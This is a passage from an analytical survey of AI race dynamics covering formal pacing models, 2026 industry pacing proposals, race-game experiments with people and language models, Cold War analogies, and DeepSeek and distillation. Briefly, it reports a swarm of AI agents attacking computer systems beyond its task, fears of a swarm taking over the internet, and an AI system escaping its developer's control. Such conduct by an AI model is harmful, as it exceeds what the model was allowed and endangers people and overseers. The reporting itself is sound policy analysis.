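### What happens if labs publish everything

Gan finds one other way to slow the labs to the coordinated pace. If they all published every capability finding immediately, they would work from one shared frontier. A lab that did more research would bring the finish equally closer for every lab, so it couldn't improve its own chance of winning. Its research would also add to the hazard common to the whole frontier, in the same proportion as it shortened the wait. Each lab would therefore weigh the full danger against the full benefit of finishing sooner,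 as a common rule does.

This looks like the opposite of the 2013 result, in which two developers who know they are exactly level take no precautions. Those developers can still break the tie by cutting corners, so knowing each other's capabilities leaves them a prize to compete for. Complete publication of research removes the prize because the labs stay level whatever they do.

Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short. A lab that publishes late has a head start until it does, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to hurry again. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings too. A theft shares findings only once and in one direction, so it wouldn't remove the reason to race either.

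### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Amodei (2026) backed the call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support.

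Amodei's first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. His second was that a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such an incident raises the hazard that companies believe they face, which can make pacing possible where it wasn't before.

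Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because AI models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. His reasoning conflicts with both formal models, in which safety advances at a steady rate even if capability research has stopped. If safety research needs powerful AI models to study, a very early or very long pause would achieve less than Gan's figures suggest.

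The essay proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access like an employee's. These evaluators would check safety commitments, report incidents and examine how models are trained. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

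Fudenberg and Koh point to embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the monitoring lag. Releasing models sooner would also shorten it, but could mean less testing. Evaluators shorten the lag only if competitors learn what they find about how fast a company is progressing. Reports on safety practices to the company's own board don't give rivals that information. Evaluators at Anthropic alone can reassure its rivals, but they tell Anthropic nothing about other companies, and an agreement to slow down fails if either side can cheat without being detected.

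### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord carries no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as voluntary but "morally binding", leaving room for later federal legislation.

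Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how much computing power a company uses for capability research. It could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would lose part of the benefit because, being safer, they would raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4%.

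The accord also does little about the monitoring lag, since it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. But it puts an outside evaluator in each of the six companies, and a later agreement could ask those evaluators to report research spending to the other signatories. That would be a much smaller step than creating a monitoring system from nothing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord but asked for legislation that goes further. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself and the overall pace of development. By then evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

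### Who would gain from a slower race

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to go public. Other critics, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

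In the equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the leader gives up its lead to get a deal, because the follower keeps racing until the two are level. Amodei's first essay says that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. A rule that held every company to the same speed would indeed preserve existing gaps, so it would favour whoever was ahead when it began. A rule that let followers catch up first would answer much of Karpf's objection, but a leader would accept it only if its lead was small.

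Competition law is a further obstacle, since rivals that agree to slow down may look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Gan suggests that the law could distinguish standards on safety and research pace from agreements on prices or output, but the model has no prices, so it can't show that such an exemption wouldn't harm customers.

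Amodei's third step faces the longest monitoring lag. It is hard to imagine a Chinese laboratory giving American evaluators employee-like access. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which would help after an accident but wouldn't show how fast a laboratory was moving. For now, each country learns of the other's progress mainly when a new model comes out, or earlier if its spies find out.

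## Experiments: how people and language models behave when they see a rival's position

The formal models discussed so far assume that every developer works out its best choice and expects its rivals to do the same. Experimenters have tested what people do in practice by paying volunteers to run a simplified AI race, and have since put language models in the volunteers' place. Players always see how far along the rival is, so the results show how they react to a visible rival, but not whether they would take more care if they knew less.

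### The game behind the experiments

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of many rounds. In each round, a player chooses Safe or Unsafe development. Unsafe development is s times as fast and avoids the cost of precautions. The probability of losing everything is p for a player that chooses Unsafe in every round and p/2 for one that chooses it in half the rounds.

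Each player follows a fixed strategy rather than calculating an equilibrium. Players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, so successful ones spread through the population. One strategy always plays Safe, another always plays Unsafe, and a third starts with Safe and then repeats the rival's last move. The third strategy responds to a rival's moves, but players have nothing to learn about a rival's strength because all are equally capable.

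Suppose the race is short and the final prize, B, dwarfs anything a player earns along the way. Two Safe players finish together after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two Unsafe players finish s times sooner but may lose everything, so each earns s(1 − p)B/(2W). Everyone is therefore better off if all play Safe when

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play needs a higher risk than that to spread, because an Unsafe player who meets a Safe one takes the whole prize. In a population split evenly between the two, a Safe player earns B/(4W) per round on average and an Unsafe one earns 3s(1 − p)B/(4W). Safe play spreads when

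p > 1 − 1/(3s)

With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the players do better if all play Unsafe. Between the thresholds, Unsafe play takes over although everyone would earn more if all played Safe. Above 78%, Safe play takes over without regulation. The copying strategy doesn't change these thresholds in a short race. In a long race, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, it does well alongside always playing Safe.

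Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that Unsafe play becomes rarer if a few players compete with many others while most compete with only a few. Spreading the players evenly over a grid made almost no difference.

### Volunteers in the race

Han and Elias Fernández Domingos then had people play the game for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid study volunteers, and 340 finished. The players competed in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them 1 step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average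 of nine rounds.

The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. A winner could suffer a setback and lose all these earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After each round, players saw their own and their rival's moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

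The table below gives the expected earnings that the rules imply for a nine-round race. The last column gives the share of the volunteers' choices that were Unsafe from the second round on.

| Cap on setback risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Volunteers' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
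| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

As in the 2013 model, any margin is enough to win, so a single Unsafe move against a rival who always plays Safe wins the whole prize. It also adds little risk, even at the 90% cap. The volunteers still played Safe about 42% of the time, perhaps because players can repay restraint in a race of many rounds.

A setback in this game wipes out only the winner's earnings, and the loser keeps its own either way. In the 2013 model, a loser is that indifferent to the winner causing a disaster only at maximum enmity (e = 1), so the experiment resembles a race between bitter enemies. It can't show how people would behave if a rival's recklessness could ruin them too.

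### What the volunteers responded to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected more Safe play at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. The two groups played Unsafe almost equally often, although the evolutionary model puts them on opposite sides of its upper threshold.

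The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. In a simple comparison, this group played Unsafe significantly more often than the others. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly states the reverse.) However, the groups played at different times and had different mixes of participants. For example, 69% of the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The effect of the cap was no longer significant once the analysis adjusted for such differences.

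Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that players answered Unsafe play with Unsafe play. The coefficient on the rival's last move was about 0.6, so a player with a 50% chance of playing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival would have a 65% chance after an Unsafe one. The type of analysis they had registered in advance gives each pair its own baseline. With that analysis, the coefficient falls to 0.28, which is a rise from 50% to 57%, and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Some of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. But the separate baselines could also hide copying, since players who copy each other end up alike.

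The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being one step ahead lowered the chance of Unsafe play from 50% to about 43%, but only when both players had just played Safe. This effect was significant in the analysis that included each player's first move (p = 0.048) but not in the one that left it out (p = 0.113). After playing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play Unsafe again, probably because players who favour Unsafe development get ahead by using it.

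A player who is certain to lose does better by playing Unsafe in this game, because it earns 1.4 units more per round and only winners can suffer a setback. Given this incentive, falling behind had surprisingly little effect. Some players may not have noticed the incentive, or may have kept hoping to win.

To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han added to the evolutionary model a strategy that opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival. When players strongly imitate success, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% at the three caps, compared with the volunteers' 64%, 56% and 56%. Its predictions come close to the data only if players imitate success weakly and often pick strategies at random, so the fit reveals little about why people chose as they did.

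### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*) ran the race with seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each playing against a copy of itself. They trained a program to predict each move from the player's own last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the risk cap and the round number. The table shows the share of Unsafe moves in the first five rounds, and how much of the program's predictive power came from the rival's last move and from the gap.

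| Player | Unsafe moves | Weight of rival's last move | Weight of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% | 33% |
| People | 56% | 48% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% | 13% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe about as often as people did, but it hardly reacted to the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. It looks responsive in the table because its rival was a copy that did the same, so the rival's last move mostly indicates which cap was in force.

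People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the volunteers. Nearly all races played by the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both of which began with Safe moves by both players. Using copies of one language model to stand in for rival companies would therefore miss much of the variety among real competitors.

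Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe in 20% of its moves when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. When the prompt described the company's head as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and leaders played Unsafe in 63% of their moves, compared with 50% for players in last place. Again, this may be because frequent Unsafe moves put a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe in about 85% of its moves whatever its position. Adding players had no consistent effect on either model.

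The prompt's description of the company's head affected the models' play far more than the state of the race did. Replacing the most cautious description with the most risk-loving one raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, so an operator can largely determine a model's behaviour in this game through the prompt. Among the volunteers, taste for risk had almost no connection with Unsafe play.

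It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a new round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Larger models may do better, but recalling the rules correctly does not prove that a model can follow the game.

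### Contests with a public ranking

Professional athletes compete for higher stakes. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied 3,763 weightlifters at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006 in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*. A lifter has six attempts and must announce the weight before each one, so the announced weight shows how much risk the lifter meant to take, whether or not the lift succeeded. A board displays every attempt and result, so everyone can work out the ranking.

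Lifters in first place took the least risk. Announced weights rose from first place down to sixth, then fell, and from about seventeenth place they were no higher than the leader's. The same athlete announced at least 1.8 kg more when sixth than when first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler estimates, which don't correct for the effect of earlier attempts on rank, put the difference at 0.9 kg. The largest jumps in risk came between first and second place and between third and fourth, where a medal is at stake.

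This pattern resembles Stafford and colleagues' model, in which a follower gambles when it is some way behind but not when it has no hope of catching up. The gaps between athletes mattered as well as their ranks. Lifters announced 1.2 kg more than usual when the athlete above them was close and the one below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less in the reverse case. They also took more risk when many competitors had similar scores, as the models of close races predict.

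Genakos and Pagliero write that revealing relative performance leads weightlifters just behind the leaders to take greater risks. Their data can't quite show that, because the ranking was public in every competition. They compare weightlifters at different ranks, and nobody knows what the same athletes would have lifted if the ranking had been hidden. A failed lift also harms only the lifter's own result.

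Results from other contests are mixed. In the laboratory tournaments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risk when their chance of winning was low or when the winner took most of the rewards. But *Leading Effect, Risk Taking, and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, a study of professional teams, found no support for the idea that the trailing side gambles in the final stage because it has nothing to lose.

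### Role-playing games about an AI race

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players can hide their progress. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI companies such as Google and Baidu, all trying to develop AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). The players came from think tanks, AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and at least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

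In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and how to divide its research effort before seeing the others' choices. A team can keep its actions or its research secret. When all research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Gan's model of full publication predicts the opposite, but companies in the game could still compete by hiring one another's researchers and choosing projects that sped up their own research.

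Secrecy didn't calm the race either. When research was secret, a team's success often depended on hacking its rivals or keeping their hackers out, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Teams also deceived one another. A company might sign a treaty to stop advancing AI until safety research was complete, then carry on in secret. The best outcomes came from trust built over several years of game time, followed by agreements with strict verification. This fits the pacing models, where the monitoring lag is important.

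Races often split the players into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc then used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. A follower in the formal models can only cut its precautions, speed up or quit. If a real government would rather attack than lose, learning that a rival is about to win could lead it to attack, a danger that those models leave out.

These lessons come from the three people who designed the game, ran it and decided on the spot whether the players' more ambitious plans succeeded. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their own views may have influenced the stories. The teams also chose for themselves whether to do their research openly or in secret, so companies that published may have differed from the others in ways that made a race more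 likely.

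## What happened when beliefs about a gap changed: missiles, satellites and DeepSeek

Governments and companies have sometimes misjudged a rival and later learned the truth. In an August 2023 draft of their article, Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate their model of races that involve luck. They sort the cases by whether the competitors knew each other's capabilities and by the size of the gap between them.

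| Case | Gap | Capabilities | Risk the laggard took, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–1961 | Large | Private | High |
| Sputnik, 1957 | Small | Public | High |
| South Africa's bomb programme | Small | Private | Low |
| States that stayed out of the nuclear race | Large | Public | Low |

Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases because they fit the model, so the cases can't test it. The history also fits the table less well than they suggest.

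### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence agencies expected a large force but disagreed about its size. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a CIA memo from May 1961, lists the agencies' 1960 forecasts. By 6 September, according to a memo published by the State Department, analysts thought that even their latest estimate was probably too high. They cut it sharply later that month in a secret report, now public as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

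| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

Emery-Xu and colleagues put the true number of Soviet missiles at four, against 40 American ones. Satellite photographs did much to correct the error. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, looked at some of them in January 1961 and found none of the large Soviet launchers. In February he said that there was no evidence of a major Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

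Many American officials mistakenly believed that the United States was far behind the Soviet Union in missiles, partly because Khrushchev was bluffing. This doesn't quite match private information in the model, where a state that doesn't know its rival's capability assigns the correct probability to each possibility.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also write that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and took their time. The September estimate gives a different explanation for the small force. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided around 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and press on with a better one. The work on the new missile was rushed. In October 1960, commanders wanted a quick launch, so technicians were repairing one of the new missiles on its launch pad with its fuel tanks full when it exploded. Dozens of people died, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin,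 the head of the Soviet missile forces.

Fear of a gap sped up American missile building, but learning the truth didn't stop it. The United States went from about 40 ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 in 1967, and nearly all of that growth came after officials knew the real balance. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. The timing makes that doubtful, although McNamara held the force to about a third of what some Air Force commanders wanted. Contracts, domestic politics and the expected growth of the Soviet force also kept the programme going.

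The effect on safety is harder to see. The Air Force developed, tested and deployed its early missiles all at once, a policy it called concurrency, and several Atlas missiles later exploded in their silos during fuelling exercises. But it had adopted that policy before anyone feared a missile gap.

In October 1961, McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev had already known this, but he could no longer bluff. The next year he sent missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to protect Cuba from invasion and how much he wanted to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The shortage probably mattered. By the September estimate, the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach Europe from Soviet territory but not the United States. Khrushchev's choice resembles a hostile laggard's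 gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model, and it counts against the idea that a wide gap is safe once everyone knows about it.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps attributes the crises of 1945 to 1962 to deep uncertainty between the superpowers, in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She argues that a fast AI race in which rivals can observe each other's progress would be safer than a slow, opaque one. The Cuban crisis only partly fits her argument, because it came after the Americans had learned the truth about the missile gap.

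The United States had failed to slow down before after learning that a rival was behind. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. In late 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the project continued at full speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the nuclear strategist Daniel Ellsberg's point that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even when Germany was clearly losing. By then it had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

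### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the launch surprised American policymakers and led President Eisenhower to give new priority to Vanguard, a delayed satellite project. The public was more surprised than the government, because American intelligence analysts had reported earlier in 1957 that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year.

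An Army team launched the first American satellite, Explorer 1, on 31 January 1958, less than three months after getting permission, using a different rocket from Vanguard. The team had flown a similar rocket in 1956 and could probably have reached orbit before the Soviets. Sputnik therefore revealed a difference in priorities as much as in capability, and the United States caught up quickly by using technology it already had.

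Vanguard is the best evidence of haste. Its engineers had scheduled a December 1957 test of a rocket whose three stages had never flown together under power. After Sputnik, the White House announced that the test would put a satellite into orbit, and the rocket exploded on the pad in front of television cameras. Nobody was hurt, but the failure damaged American prestige. In the race models, a disaster harms every competitor, so a country's willingness to risk embarrassing itself is weak evidence that it would risk a catastrophe.

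The competition also left room for caution. The United States created NASA in 1958 and by the mid-1960s was spending over 4% of the federal budget on it. When a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in January 1967, NASA redesigned the spacecraft and flew no crew for 20 months, even though it was still trying to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon.

### Hidden bombs and mutual inspections

Emery-Xu and colleagues use South Africa as their example of secrecy preventing a race. The country completed six bombs, mostly during the 1980s, and its president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed them in 1993 after ordering their destruction. Their draft calls the bombs thermonuclear, but they were simple fission weapons made with enriched uranium.

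The secret had partly come out years earlier. In August 1977, the Soviet Union spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States. Under pressure from several governments, South Africa abandoned the site but went on to build the bombs, and the discovery led it to hide the work more carefully. Outsiders couldn't check the programme's safety, though South Africa stored each bomb in two halves in separate vaults.

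No race followed, but South Africa had no close rival. Its neighbours had no bomb programmes, and the superpowers had thousands of warheads. The case can't show what would happen if one of two evenly matched rivals hid its progress.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as an example of a large, public gap. States without nuclear weapons could see how far behind they were, and most accepted inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power. Argentina and Brazil, which the article cites as examples of restraint, ran secret uranium enrichment programmes outside the treaty during the 1970s and 1980s, and each watched the other more closely than it watched the superpowers.

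Disclosure between near equals calmed the rivalry between Argentina and Brazil. Argentina told Brazil in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, shortly before announcing it publicly, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. Their presidents toured each other's nuclear plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect both programmes. This case looks much more like the pacing models than the static ones, since each side could see whether the other was keeping its word. Both countries had also returned to civilian rule, which eased the rivalry.

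*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Critics of the analogy note that AI is harder to detect than nuclear weapons.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had appeared as a preview four months earlier, and DeepSeek published R1's weights. DeepSeek had also reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research. Many investors had assumed that American companies had a long lead protected by their heavy spending. On 27 January, the chip maker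 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value.

That day, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". A few days later he said the company would keep a smaller lead than in earlier years. These remarks are direct evidence that a revealed gap changed what a leading company believed and intended, though the release dates are less clear evidence.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces its o3 model, and says a smaller version, o3-mini, will come out around the end of January |
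| 17 January 2025 | Altman says that o3-mini is finished and will ship in about two weeks |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini |
| 12 February | Altman drops the plan to release o3 separately |
| 4 April | Altman reinstates it |
| 16 April | OpenAI releases o3 |

OpenAI released o3-mini on the schedule it had announced before R1 came out, and released o3 two and a half months later. It may have brought forward other products, but it had not published planned release dates for them that could be compared with the actual ones.

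Testing time did shrink, though it had begun shrinking earlier. OpenAI spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. The Decoder mentions April 2025 reports that safety reviews had become much shorter since then, and quotes OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, who said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, compares the companies' own reports on their models and finds that outside testing typically lasted days or weeks in 2025, whereas in 2023 companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months.

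Brundage attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. If better methods explained all of it, he argues, companies would be fixing more of the known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. But competition among American companies could have produced the same pressure. In July 2024, six months before R1, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week.

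President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. In April 2025, his administration restricted sales to China of H20 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, but it allowed them again that summer. CAISI published a critical evaluation of DeepSeek's models that autumn. Restricting chip sales is an attempt to widen the gap, and testing a rival's models is safety work, so neither is the corner-cutting that the formal models predict.

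### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI changed the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision.

The full text, in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), allows the change only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that its own change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledges the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and publish information to back this up. OpenAI therefore can't let its safeguards fall below a careless rival's, but it can still weaken them almost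 to the rival's level.

A rival's capability alone doesn't trigger the clause, so if an equally capable competitor released a well-protected model, OpenAI would have no grounds to change anything. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a careful state takes fewer precautions against a careless one because it might otherwise lose. OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is instead that its safeguards prevent less harm once a similar dangerous model is available elsewhere. This makes sense for misuse, since a terrorist could use the unprotected model. It makes less sense for a system that escapes its developer's control, because a rival's carelessness wouldn't reduce the harm that system could do.

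Nothing in the document links the clause to DeepSeek. Brundage notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if others do, and Anthropic adopted such a provision in October 2024, before R1's release. OpenAI said it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, but it attributed the faster pace to new training methods.

OpenAI's next move shows how a rival's release can affect safety in both directions. R1's popularity had increased the pressure on OpenAI to publish a model's weights, which OpenAI planned to do in July 2025. Despite this pressure, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, and OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained the model to be dangerous, as an attacker might. OpenAI released the model in August, partly because the altered version was only slightly more capable in biology than open models already available,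 several of them Chinese. DeepSeek and its Chinese competitors had thus given OpenAI a reason to publish the model and also made it easier to call the model safe.

A later and larger increase in precautions followed an accident. In August 2026, a month after headlines declared that a Chinese model had erased the American lead, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described stronger monitoring and said that new safeguards were guiding the pace of its work. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and signs that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The 2025 framework required it to halt development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. A company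 that thought it was level with its rivals and cared only about winning would have been unlikely to accept that extra computing load. But OpenAI may not have thought it was level, since Chinese models still trailed on the hardest tests.

### Accusations of copying

Within days of R1's release, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. This technique, called distillation, trains a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but American companies forbid competitors from distilling theirs. Unlike a thief who takes the weights, a company that distills a rival's model gets only answers and still needs the chips and skill to train its own model.

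The accusations grew in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, it reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The reported periods differ in length, so the table adds a rough daily rate.

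| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

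On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of such campaigns. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) describes them as "at an industrial scale". If Chinese companies relied heavily on answers from American models, they were less capable on their own than their released models suggested, and the American lead was larger than it appeared. But as EconoTimes points out, the disclosures don't measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. Counting the exchanges wouldn't measure it either, because a laboratory might learn more from a few thousand difficult answers than from millions of easy ones.

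The clearest documented response was tighter security. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. Some customers had to update their software, and the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. Companies have a commercial reason to take such precautions, which protect their lead, so taking them is little evidence of whether a company would accept a delay to prevent a disaster.

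China's commerce ministry called the US distillation claims groundless, described distillation as common practice and threatened to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing had already made a similar accusation against American companies in July, according to AFP's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Such exchanges may raise enmity, meaning each side's hostility to the other's success. In most of the race models, greater enmity makes developers less careful whatever they believe about the gap.

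## A revealed theft put through the models

Spies tell one side of a race how far the other has got, and they can shorten the leader's lead. If they get caught, the two sides also become more hostile. A 2021 essay on nuclear espionage and its lessons for AI put these effects into the 2013 model, in which a small visible gap and high enmity both raise the risk of disaster. It concluded that people who worry about AI accidents have a reason to help stop spies even if they don't care which side wins.

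### What the atomic spies changed

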